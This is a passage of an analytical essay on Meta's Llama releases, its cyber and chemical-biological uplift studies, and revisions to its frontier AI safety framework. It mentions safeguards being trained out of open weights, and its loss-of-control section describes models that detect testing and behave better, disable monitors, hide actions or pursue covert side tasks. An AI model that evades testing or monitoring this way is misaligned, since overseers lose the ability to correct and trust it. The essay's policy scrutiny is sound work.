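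Commercial strategy better explains Meta's choice. OpenAI sold access to its models, while Meta made its money from advertising. Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that charging for Meta's language models was unlikely to bring in much revenue soon, according to Bloomberg (2023). By giving them away, Meta therefore gave up little revenue and could hurt its rivals a good deal. Axios expected Llama 2 to attract developers who might otherwise have used OpenAI, and The Decoder reported that it was expected to slow OpenAI's growth. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success, according to the U.S. Senate letter. The licence's two unusual restrictions fit this explanation well, since both protect Meta from competitors. So does Zuckerberg's later argument, quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Meta Open-Sources Its AI*,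 that other open models would exist anyway.

Meta explained its decision partly on safety grounds. When it launched Llama 2, Meta (2023) wrote that "we believe it's safer", because thousands of outsiders could test an open model and find its problems quickly. The Decoder reported that Zuckerberg had made the same case before the release, but had said Meta would have to think again if AI reached superintelligence. The belief may well have been sincere, as Meta had shared its research and software for years, but it also suited Meta's business. OpenAI had once been open too, but had since decided that openness was "just not wise" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*), a view that suited its own business.

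There are two problems with safety as the reason for the change. First, outsiders can find a flaw in an open model, but Meta can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. Second, Meta had restricted LLaMA in February specifically to prevent misuse, and it is hard to see why openness would make models safer in July but not five months earlier. Meta could have replied that Llama 2-Chat had safety training and LLaMA had none, but on the same day it also released base models without that training.

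A likely reason for the extra testing is that Meta now wanted a substitute for ChatGPT. Touvron and colleagues wrote that no earlier open model was a suitable one, because the closed products had gone through extensive training that made them more useful and safer. A business would be unlikely to offer its customers a chatbot that answered like LLaMA, so the competition that led Meta to give its models away was also a reason to make them better behaved. Distance from the frontier doesn't easily explain the testing, because Llama 2 was further behind the leading model than LLaMA had been and so was not more dangerous relative to other models. The senators can't have prompted it either, because the red teaming took several months and must have begun before their letter.

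## What did Meta test before it released the Llama 3 models?

In 2024 Meta's open-weight models came closer to the frontier than they have before or since. Meta released Llama 3 in April, Llama 3.1 in July and Llama 3.2 in September. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, was about level with the best closed models on Epoch AI's index, and Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* also put it roughly on par with OpenAI's and Google's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports Meta's own comparisons, in which human raters liked the model's answers about as much as GPT-4's, and it had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta could no longer justify a short safety test by saying its model was weak.

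Meta did more testing than before and published more about it. Meta (2024) wrote in the model card for the April release that outside experts had compared Llama 3 with web search as a source of help with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons, but it did not give the results. In July it described two uplift studies with human participants, one on cyberattacks and one on chemical and biological weapons.

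Meta loosened its licence as its models improved. The Llama 3.1 licence dropped one of Llama 2's two commercial restrictions by letting developers use the model's output to improve other AI models for the first time, a change that the programmer Simon Willison welcomed. The rising-stakes prediction would suggest tighter access at this point unless the tests had shown that the model was harmless, so whether the release fits the prediction depends largely on how good the tests were.

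### The cyberattack study

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 62 Meta employees. Half had experience breaking into computer systems, and the other half ("novices") had technical backgrounds but weren't security experts. Each person had an hour to attack each of two practice machines on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service. In the first hour they could use a search engine but no language model. In the second they could also use Llama 3.1 405B in a chat window.

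An attack had four phases: finding out what was running on the target, spotting a weakness, getting in, and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer checked their times against a log of what they had typed.

The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22 per cent. On phases they reached both times, they were about nine minutes faster on average with the model. None of them took full control of a machine in either hour. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant. If the model had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time for the novices (p = 0.34) and about three-quarters of the time for the experts (p = 0.75).

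This is weak evidence that the model was no help. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects and that they had wanted a bigger sample. With 71 completed phases in total, the model would have had to nearly double the rate at which novices completed phases for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, according to a rough calculation using a standard formula for this kind of test. The novices' results are compatible with the model having slowed them by about a fifth, doubled their speed, or anything in between.

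Everybody used the model in the second hour, so some of the apparent improvement could have come from practice. On the other hand, some sessions ran late, which may have rushed people in that hour, and one participant was reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because observers might want to see them. Both machines were also among the easiest on the site, so the study provides little evidence about harder targets.

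Meta's summaries claimed slightly more than the data supported. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a difference that wasn't statistically significant as "insignificant uplift", which most readers would take to mean a small uplift. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) states more carefully that the company had "not detected a meaningful uplift".

The researchers also tested whether the model could attack a computer by itself. In 23 runs, Llama 3.1 405B sent commands to a Windows machine in a simulated ransomware attack. It was good at finding open services, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. This result is more convincing than the human study because the model wasn't close to succeeding. However, Meta used only simple prompts. Wan and colleagues point out that Google researchers had raised models' scores on an earlier version of Meta's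 hacking benchmark by up to 20 times by giving them better tools and a more structured way of working.

### The chemical and biological weapons study

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a study in which teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each plan had to cover how to obtain, produce, weaponize and deliver an agent.

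The control teams could use the internet. The other teams had the internet and a Llama 3 model, which could search the web, run calculations and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each stage of each plan on its accuracy, its detail, how well it would avoid detection and how likely it was to succeed. They used a Delphi process, in which experts typically judge separately, see a summary of everyone's judgements and then revise their own. Meta combined the stage scores into one score for each plan.

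Meta found no significant uplift overall, or when it looked separately at the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models or at chemical and biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

The test was demanding in some ways. The teams with the model had better tools than most people who download Llama would set up. The control teams had no language model, so Meta had less room than under its current definition of uplift to excuse a dangerous model by saying that a rival's is just as dangerous.

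The paper doesn't give the number of teams, their average scores or a p-value. Meta ran a smaller study first to check that the sample would be large enough, but readers can judge that check only if they know how large an effect Meta wanted to detect. A sample large enough to show that a model doubles the quality of a plan could still be too small to detect a 20% improvement. The separate results for each model and type of weapon would be weaker evidence still, since each drew on fewer teams.

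An average can also hide a large benefit to a few people, and those few matter most when the weapon could kill thousands. The teams also only wrote plans. Making a real weapon takes laboratory work too, and the study didn't measure how much, if at all, a model would help with that.

Outside evidence was consistent with Meta's. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reviewed models with widely available weights and found that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on these tasks. Meta was therefore probably right that Llama 3.1 added little danger of this kind in July 2024, but an outsider could not have shown this from the figures Meta published.

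### Did Meta test the model that attackers would use?

Three days after Meta released Llama 3.1, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected that Meta seemed to have tested only the version trained to avoid dangerous answers. The group's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) called this "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". Researchers had already removed the safeguards from Llama 2 for about $200.

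This objection is partly unfair, because in the hacking study Meta gave people an "unmoderated" version of the model, and in a test of phishing (writing messages that trick people into compromising their security) it used a "helpful-only" version, without the usual safety training. The objection is stronger for the study of chemical and biological weapons, because Meta's description doesn't mention a version like these. Any refusals in that study would have lowered the measured uplift.

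Neither study tested a model that someone had trained further for hacking or weapons work. Wan and colleagues list such training as one way attackers might do better than Meta's tests suggested, and leave it to future research. But once Meta had published Llama 3.1's weights, people could apply new methods to them indefinitely.

The safeguards Meta released alongside the model don't solve this problem. One of them, Llama Guard 3, is a smaller model that checks requests and answers. It cut rule-breaking answers from Llama 3.1 by 65 per cent on average, although in English it also roughly doubled the number of harmless requests refused. This filter is useful to a company running a customer service chatbot, but a criminal would leave it out.

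### Llama 3.2 and the European Union

Llama 3.2, released on 25 September 2024, included the first Llama models that could interpret images. Meta mostly relied on the tests it had done for Llama 3.1. This was reasonable for hacking risks, since hacking seldom depends on pictures and, as *Llama Herd Expands* explains, Meta built the new models by attaching an image-reading component to unchanged Llama 3.1 models.

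It was less obviously reasonable for biology. In an interview that April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked Zuckerberg what would happen if a future model could look at a Petri dish and explain why a smallpox sample hadn't grown. The NTIA also reported concern among experts that models able to handle more than text would become better laboratory assistants. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, says that the company ran extra tests and judged that image understanding was unlikely to have increased the model's scientific abilities, but it gives no figures.

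The licence did not allow people living in the European Union, or companies based there, to use the image models. They could still use products that other companies had built with those models, and the restriction didn't apply to the two small text-only models. Meta gave no reason in the licence, but it had told Axios in July that it would hold back its multimodal models because European regulation was unpredictable. Axios reported that the dispute was about privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training. This was the tightest limit on access to any Llama model of 2024, but it was a response to legal risk, so we can infer little from it about how dangerous Meta thought the models were.

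### Zuckerberg's case for open release

On the day Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg argued for openness on commercial and safety grounds in an open letter, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*.

He first pointed out that companies once sold their own closed versions of the Unix operating system, but the free alternative, Linux, eventually became the standard. He expected AI to go the same way. The comparison is flawed because Linux programmers can read and rewrite all of the source code, whereas Llama's users get a finished model without its training data. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Very few of Llama's users could afford to train a replacement, either.

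Next, he argued that businesses want models they can adapt, run cheaply and use without sending private data to another company. This is true of many businesses, as Llama's popularity suggests. Open models are therefore useful, but a developer still has to decide whether a particular one is safe to publish.

Zuckerberg wrote that openness was also good for Meta, because it didn't sell access to models and didn't want to depend on a competitor's technology as it already depended on Apple's phones. Sceptics thought Meta's business interests were the real explanation. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), they argued that Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field by giving a powerful model away. If they were right, Meta would release its models openly only as long as that suited its business.

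Zuckerberg's main safety argument was that if everybody has similar models, governments and large institutions will be able to keep criminals in check because they have more computing power. He had made a version of this argument to Patel, using the example of a hacker with a weak AI attacking a system protected by a stronger one. Patel objected that biological weapons may not work like that, because nobody can distribute a new vaccine as quickly as a software company can send a fix to millions of computers, which takes a day. Zuckerberg conceded, "I don't know that everything in the world is like that", and agreed that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had an AI to counter the threat.

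He also claimed that keeping models closed wouldn't keep them from China, because spies could steal weights that fit on a small storage device. This is a serious point about governments with good intelligence services, but it is weaker for terrorists, criminals and poorer states, which might never manage such a theft but can easily download a file. The risk of theft is also a reason for AI companies to improve their poor security.

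Finally, he warned that closed AI would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. He had told Patel that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a uniquely strong AI than about AI being widespread. This is probably his best argument, and Patel largely accepted it. But open release would only partly solve this problem. Zuckerberg said in the interview that outsiders could improve a Llama model only up to a point before they needed the next generation, and Meta would decide whether to publish that.

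Zuckerberg was more confident in the letter than he had been in April, when he told Patel that he hadn't committed to releasing everything Meta built and that a qualitative change in capability could end open release. When Patel asked what kind of change would count, Zuckerberg said it depended on which behaviours Meta couldn't mitigate, and didn't name a capability.

That test is sensible for a closed model but awkward for an open one because, as Patel pointed out in the same conversation, anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Zuckerberg agreed and added that some people in bad faith would try. By his test, Meta should have withheld any open model with a seriously dangerous capability, because it couldn't count on the safeguards lasting. He expected the problem to stay hypothetical for the foreseeable future. Meta didn't publish thresholds for such a decision until its February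 2025 framework, and by that July Zuckerberg sounded more cautious about openness.

### Military use of Llama

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early Llama model to build a military tool called ChatBIT (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the Chinese army's leading research academy, had described the tool in a paper published that June. They had trained the model further to gather and process intelligence and to answer military questions, and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

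It isn't clear which Llama the army's researchers used. Pomfret and Pang identify it as Llama 2 13B, but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the original LLaMA. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B. If it was the original, the researchers had adapted a model that Meta tried to restrict to approved researchers, and the lesson would be as much about the 2023 leak as about open release. In a separate paper, two researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

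Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which it had few ways of enforcing.

There is little evidence that ChatBIT was any good. The researchers wrote that it beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this. Reuters could not confirm its abilities or learn whether the army had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that it had achieved much. The researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogues, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train most models. That comparison is a little misleading, because Meta had already done the expensive part of the training, and adapting a finished model takes far less data than building one.

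A few days after the Reuters report, Meta relaxed its ban on military use for the United States. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US government agencies and contractors could use Llama for national security work. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* adds that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand got similar access. In one early use, Oracle was organising aircraft maintenance documents with Llama so that technicians could diagnose faults faster.

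Deals with contractors usually take longer than a weekend to arrange, so the change was probably not a reaction to ChatBIT, despite the timing. Fortune suggested that Meta wanted to establish Llama as the American open-source standard just as the official definitions were excluding it. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, treats the change as a case of a Western company appearing to ignore its ethical principles. Clegg presented it as a responsible use that would strengthen American leadership in AI.

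Meta dropped a restriction for users it approved of, but it could not enforce that restriction against others. The Chinese researchers had published their paper on ChatBIT in June, five months before Meta made the exception.

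## What did Meta's written safety framework promise, and how was it rewritten?

In May 2024, the month of an international AI summit in Seoul, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories were expected to publish rules for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February, about a week before the summit. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman predicted in *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that several more companies would publish theirs within days to "look like they're meeting" the commitments.

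Meta (2025) numbered this edition version 1.1. Meta renamed version 2 the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The change log dates version 2 to 7 April 2026, and Meta published it the next day along with Muse Spark. Version 2 is stricter on most points, particularly for a developer whose models trail the frontier. But Meta dropped its promise to stop developing a model it couldn't make safe.

### How Meta rates a model's danger

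In both versions, Meta starts by listing catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, it writes threat scenarios that describe how a model could help cause it. It then works out which abilities a model would need, such as PhD-level knowledge of the relevant branch of biology, and tests for them. If the model has those abilities, Meta runs harder tests, such as uplift studies, and rates the model's risk as critical, high or moderate.

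Meta said in 2025 that it started from outcomes because the same ability can be used for good or harm, and because the disasters worth preventing change less than the technology does. To fall under the framework, an outcome must also meet four conditions. Meta must be able to trace a plausible route to it, the harm must be devastating, existing tools must not make it possible, and the damage must be immediate or impossible to repair. Meta leaves slower or more repairable harms to its other safety rules.

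Under version 1.1, a model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta couldn't reduce that risk in the planned deployment. "Uniquely enable" meant that the scenario wouldn't happen without that particular model. A model was high-risk if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario without making the whole scenario possible. Anything less was moderate. Meta didn't quantify "significant" because it thought the science of testing wasn't good enough. Experts would judge each case and senior managers would approve the result.

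The table sets out the main differences between the two versions.

| Clause | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Action for a critical model | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Action for a high-risk model | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Action for a moderate model | "Release" | "Deploy" |
| Trigger for critical | Model uniquely enables a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Same test for deployment, or further development could substantially contribute to a scenario |
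| Trigger for high | Significant uplift towards a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Access inside Meta | Critical: a few experts. High: a core research team | "Heightened access controls" for both, with no limit on numbers |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Attack on a company network | Fully automated, against best-practice defences | Model contributes to it, against typical defences |
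| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models (introduction), or only those that exceed them (definitions) | Those likely to beat Meta's existing models in a risk area, among others, or trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| When a harm counts as new | Existing tools can't cause it | Existing tools can't cause it without general-purpose AI |
| Publication | General plan to share information in model cards and papers | Preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed |

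### What the new labels changed

Meta appears to have loosened its framework. The label "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and in the change log for version 2, Meta describes all three levels as "now" letting a model proceed once safeguards have lowered the risk to moderate.

But Meta had allowed this all along for high-risk models. Under "Do not release", it gave the instruction to add safeguards until the risk fell to moderate, and it labelled moderate-risk models "Release". Stein-Perlman read the rule this way in 2025, summarising it as a commitment to mitigate significant uplift before external release. Elsewhere in version 1.1, Meta wrote more bluntly that it would not release a high-risk model externally, but the two passages are consistent if this ban applied to the model before Meta had added safeguards.

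Meta also exaggerates the difference between the old and new triggers in its change log. It says "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main test for both high and critical models, but "uniquely enable" was never the test for high-risk models. The old test for those models was significant uplift, which is close to the new one, since Meta defines a substantial contribution as being a material factor in an outcome.

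The critical level changed more. Meta can now rate a model critical because of what might happen while it is still being built, such as theft of the weights, misuse by employees, or harm the model causes by acting on its own. In 2025 Meta tied the critical rating to the planned deployment, so a model that was dangerous to develop but safe to deploy had no clear place in the scheme.

### The promise to stop

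In the introduction to version 1.1, Meta promised to "stop development and implement the measures" in its table if a model reached the critical level and the company couldn't mitigate the risk. Meta cut the words "stop development and" from that sentence in version 2. The new table lets Meta continue developing a model at the critical level if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta doesn't define "acceptable".

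Meta's old framework promised to pause development and then follow a four-step process. Meta would first try to reduce the risk to moderate. It would then check whether an attacker still faced other obstacles. If so, it would add those obstacles to the framework as new threat scenarios and rate the model again. If not, it would keep development paused until it had identified adequate safeguards.

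The third step allowed Meta to end the pause by revising the rules that had caused it. Suppose a burglary requires picking a lock and then opening a safe, and a model can teach anyone to pick the lock. Meta could add the safe to its scenarios, find that the model didn't help with opening it, and lower the rating from critical to high. The reasoning is sound, because the burglary fails if either part fails. The model would still have needed safeguards before release.

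Stein-Perlman thought Meta had an easier way to avoid ever having to stop developing a model. The rule applied only if Meta couldn't mitigate the risk in the "proposed deployment context", and Meta chose the context. If a model was too dangerous for the public, the company could propose giving it to a few vetted laboratories instead. It could also point out that very aggressive safeguards would make the model safe, even if they made it much less useful. In either case, development could continue.

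If he is right, deleting the promise changed little in practice. The deletion still matters because journalists, employees and regulators can more easily hold a company to a promise to stop than to a promise to keep risks acceptable.

In another, stricter passage of version 2, Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only if it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. Taken alone, this is tougher than the 2025 rule, which required Meta only to identify adequate safeguards before resuming work. Version 2 therefore contains two different conditions for continuing, and a company trying to release quickly would have reason to follow the vaguer one.

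Meta also loosened its internal security rules. In 2025 it limited access to a critical model to a small number of experts, and access to a high-risk model to a core research team. It has since dropped both limits and now promises heightened controls on access to the weights, although it acknowledges that keeping a critical model secure could require restrictions too tight for active development. Oddly, in both versions Meta promises to protect a critical model only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but attaches no such condition for high-risk models.

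### How good do the safeguards have to be?

Meta can release a high-risk model once safeguards have lowered the risk, so the framework is only as strict as its test of those safeguards. Version 1.1 had no such test. Its four examples of safeguards were further training, filters against misuse, checks on users' location and sanctions status, and staged release. Stein-Perlman called them "not promising, insofar as they're detailed". They are weaker still for an open-weight model, since users can undo or bypass most of them.

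Version 2 sets numerical thresholds, but some are lenient. BioTIER, for example, is a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. To pass, a model rated above moderate must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use a typical range of tricks to get round its refusals. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to three in five questions under attack. Meta describes these figures as illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier models, but they are still hard to reconcile with its requirement, in the same part of the framework, for "strong additional evidence" that safeguards can withstand attack.

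An open release should be much harder to justify, because Meta must now account for attackers who can retrain the model. A model that was high-risk before safeguards seems unlikely to be moderate-risk as an open release unless Meta had removed the dangerous knowledge from the model. Stein-Perlman read version 1.1 similarly, taking it to mean mainly that Meta wouldn't publish the weights of a dangerous model.

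Meta's stated plans for openness also changed. In 2025 it wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models". Meta left that sentence out of version 2. It still counts sharing weights among the benefits of openness, but only where the framework's processes allow it.

### Easier cyber targets and a new kind of risk

Stein-Perlman also complained that version 1.1's thresholds for cyberattacks seemed very high. To meet them, a model had to automate an entire attack on a corporate network protected by the latest security updates and multi-factor authentication. A model that could cripple a hospital running old software might have fallen well below them. Meta defended its approach in general by saying that it avoided overstating risk based on abilities alone, and so avoided holding back harmless models.

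In version 2 Meta moved closer to its critic's position. It now counts attacks on networks with typical defences, and attacks that a model contributes to without carrying out every step. It made similar changes to its scenario about unknown flaws in popular software. In 2025 the model had to find and exploit such flaws before defenders could fix them, in software with the best available protections. Now it has to find flaws that would take an expert team at least a month, at much lower cost or in much less time, and the software no longer has to have those protections. For scams, a model that greatly expands an operation now counts even if it doesn't run all of it. All three outcomes must involve large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, which is a modest restriction in a framework about catastrophes.

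To test for these abilities, Meta says it starts with simple hacking puzzles and estimates the model's chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. If that chance is below 75 per cent in every category of puzzle, the model counts as moderate or lower. The test is sensitive because, if the attempts are independent, a model with only a 13 per cent chance of success on each attempt reaches the 75 per cent threshold (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

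Meta treats a model that triggers this warning as provisionally high-risk and won't deploy it before running harder tests, which are much less sensitive. In one example, a model is high-risk if it breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without triggering any alerts. A model that took over the network but triggered an alert would not meet that criterion, though many organisations respond slowly to alerts.

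Meta also revised its biological scenarios without listing the revision among the key changes in its log. In 2025 one scenario described small groups with limited skills consistently carrying out complex laboratory procedures with a model's help. It listed abilities such as interpreting scientific images, which was close to a concern about Petri dishes that Dwarkesh Patel had raised with Zuckerberg the year before. Version 2 replaced this scenario with one about making weak attacks more damaging. Laboratory help may still count under a broader scenario about complex chemical and biological work, so the practical effect may be small. But Meta also extended its outcome on high-impact weapons for skilled groups to include chemical weapons.

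The biggest addition is loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down a powerful AI system, and can't feasibly regain that ability. Meta focuses on two current safeguards, its ability to test AI systems before deployment and to monitor them afterwards, rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow. A model could undermine testing by recognising when it is being tested and behaving better than usual. It could undermine monitoring by disabling the monitor or hiding what it is doing.

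Meta again tests in two stages. A model moves to the harder stage if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or can carry out a hidden side task without doing its main task noticeably worse. The harder tests include doing the work of a senior research engineer at Meta. Some of the acceptance limits are lenient here too. Meta's examples are a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty, and no more than 50 per cent on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. Meta regards this area of testing as immature and expects to change the limits.

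### Two clauses that favoured a company behind its rivals

Version 1.1 was least demanding for companies that trailed the leaders, as Meta did. Section 1 explicitly excluded trailing models from its definition of frontier AI. The introduction was slightly broader, covering forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the most advanced, so it included models exactly level with the leaders, which Section 1 did not. Neither passage covered models that were behind, so the rules, read literally, didn't apply to Llama 4 Maverick, which trailed the leader when Meta released it two months later.

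Worrying most about the most capable models makes some sense and fits the rising-stakes prediction, but the exemption depended on how a model ranked against others, which is a poor guide to danger. Once the best models can help with weapons, a model several months behind them may be able to help too. A model can also be mediocre overall but excellent at biology, and in 2025 Meta didn't specify whether it would compare models' overall ability or their ability in particular fields.

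Version 2 covers a new model that is likely to be more capable in any area of risk than "our existing models or the most advanced models". This would normally include a new flagship even if Meta lagged behind its competitors, because a company's new flagship normally beats its old one. Version 2 also covers a model that is likely to equal one Meta has already found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards, and any model trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, however capable it is. A smaller model that is weaker than Meta's existing ones could still fall outside the rules, provided it isn't as capable as a model Meta has already found dangerous.

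The other favourable clause limited the framework to new harms. The 2025 version covered an outcome only if nobody could already bring it about at the same scale and cost with "existing tools and resources". Those resources could include a rival's AI model. Meta also wrote that it might remove outcomes that no longer met its conditions. So if a rival released a model that made some catastrophe possible, Meta could conclude that the danger was no longer new and remove it from the framework.

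In version 2, Meta compares a model's dangers with those in a world that has existing tools but no general-purpose AI, so a danger can count as new even if a rival's model already poses it. This may be the most important change for a company that trails its rivals, and Meta left it out of its list of key changes.

Meta didn't apply the change consistently, though. It still defines an uplift study as one in which the comparison group can use existing AI models. Similarly, the test in the cyber scenarios is whether a model makes an attack cheaper or faster than it would be without "Frontier AI", which Meta defines as models it is developing itself. Taken literally, this definition would put rivals' models back into the comparison. Meta probably didn't intend that, but it should fix the wording.

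### A model no worse than a rival's

A hypothetical case shows how much these clauses matter. Suppose a rival has released a free, downloadable model that can guide people with little training through making a known biological weapon. Meta then builds a model called Cedar, which matches the rival's model at this but is worse at most other things. Cedar is still the best model Meta has built, and Meta wants to publish its weights.

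Under version 1.1, Meta could approve the release in any of four ways:

- Cedar trails the most advanced models overall, so the framework arguably doesn't cover it.
- Even if it does, people can already make the weapon with an existing tool, so the outcome isn't new and Meta can remove it from the list.
- If Meta leaves the outcome on the list, Cedar doesn't uniquely enable anything, because an attacker could use the rival's model. It therefore isn't critical.
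- In an uplift study, the comparison group can use the rival's model as well. Cedar adds almost nothing, so Meta rates it moderate, and the label for moderate is "Release".

In 2025, Stein-Perlman identified the last of these as a loophole, with the qualification that the existing model must be similarly dangerous given how its developer has deployed it. If the rival offered its model only through an app that refused such requests, a careful assessor would find uplift even under version 1.1.

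Under version 2, Cedar is covered because it is better at biology than Meta's earlier models. The outcome stays on the list because the rival's model no longer counts as an existing tool. Meta would then ask whether Cedar could be a material factor in an attack. It says it will, where possible, compare a model's results with a level of performance that would remove an obstacle for attackers, such as human expert performance. By that measure, Cedar is high-risk. Meta would have to reduce the risk to moderate even though attackers can retrain the model, so it probably couldn't publish the weights. It might still offer Cedar through an app with filters.

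This result isn't guaranteed, because Meta could still find that Cedar made no difference if it relied on an uplift study whose comparison group used existing AI models. Meta also considers tests and incidents involving other companies' models when it estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. That evidence could show that a type of model has caused real harm, but Meta could also use it to argue that one more such model wouldn't matter.

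The old approach has a reasonable defense. If a dangerous model is already available to everybody, withholding an equally dangerous one does little to stop attackers and deprives everyone else of a useful product. But every company can make the same argument. Only the first to release a dangerous model faces a restriction, so the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for the rest. The comparison can also go out of date. If the rival's model were available only through an app, the rival could withdraw it or improve its filters a month later, while copies of Cedar would stay in circulation.

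### The duty to publish

In 2025 Meta promised to continue sharing "relevant information" about its models but didn't commit to publishing any particular test. Under version 2 it must publish a preparedness report for every frontier release, whether open or closed. The report must describe the tests, the safeguards, the release decision, how much time and access the testers had, evidence from any earlier use of the model, and known weaknesses in the tests. Meta can leave out trade secrets but should explain what it omits as far as it safely can.

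This is a substantial improvement, and Meta has published reports under the new rules. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the results, the process that led to the launch, the methods and the security of the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* is shorter and covers a version of the model that reasons for longer and coordinates several AI agents. It repeats only the tests most relevant to those additions. Version 2 allows some reductions of this kind, since minor modifications inherit the original model's rating and don't need a new report.

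The reporting requirement has gaps. Meta has to publish each report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which could mean afterwards. For an open-weight release, that could be too late for Meta to act on any mistake a critic finds. Reports about models that Meta uses only internally go to "relevant authorities" where Meta considers that appropriate, not to the public.

The timing of version 2 is also awkward. Meta called it "significantly updated and more rigorous" and released it the same day as Muse Spark, the first model it judged by the new rules. Meta had therefore finished testing the model before outsiders saw the thresholds, and could have chosen thresholds it knew the model would meet. There is no sign that it did, but publishing the rules a few months earlier would have removed the doubt.

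### The framework's third name

In July 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* assessed that model under what was still called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. By 15 October, the name had changed again. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote that it had tested the model under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

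The announcement doesn't specify those thresholds or explain how the framework differs from version 2, so the new name alone isn't evidence that Meta made its rules stricter or looser. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and it put detailed results in the model card. Under version 2, Meta had to update its preparedness report "promptly" for certain changes, including a move from closed to open release. When Meta published the weights in October, it described the full evaluation report as "available soon".

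## What happened with Llama 4 and its benchmark version?

In April 2025, two months after publishing its first safety framework, Meta released Llama 4. It advertised the release with a leaderboard score from a version that nobody could download. That version ranked second, while the one Meta released ranked 32nd. Most critics questioned Meta's honesty. Far fewer asked whether Meta had tested Llama 4 for danger, although it published less about such testing than it had for Llama 3.

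### The release weekend

DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model R1 had been well ahead of Meta's best model since January 2025. On 5 April, Meta published the weights of two new models, Scout and Maverick, which it described in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Both are "mixture of experts" models, which cost less to run because they use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion, but each uses only 17 billion at a time. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, up from 128,000 for Llama 3.

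Meta also previewed Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that it had used to help train Maverick. Meta called Behemoth "among the world's smartest LLMs" and reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Behemoth was still in training, so outsiders couldn't check those results.

Meta wrote that Maverick beat GPT-4o and matched DeepSeek's V3 at reasoning and coding. It did not compare Maverick with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model Meta most needed to beat. The omission was defensible because R1 was a reasoning model and Maverick, like V3, was not. Meta also claimed that Maverick offered the best performance for its cost, citing "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena".

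### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where anyone can type a request and compare answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

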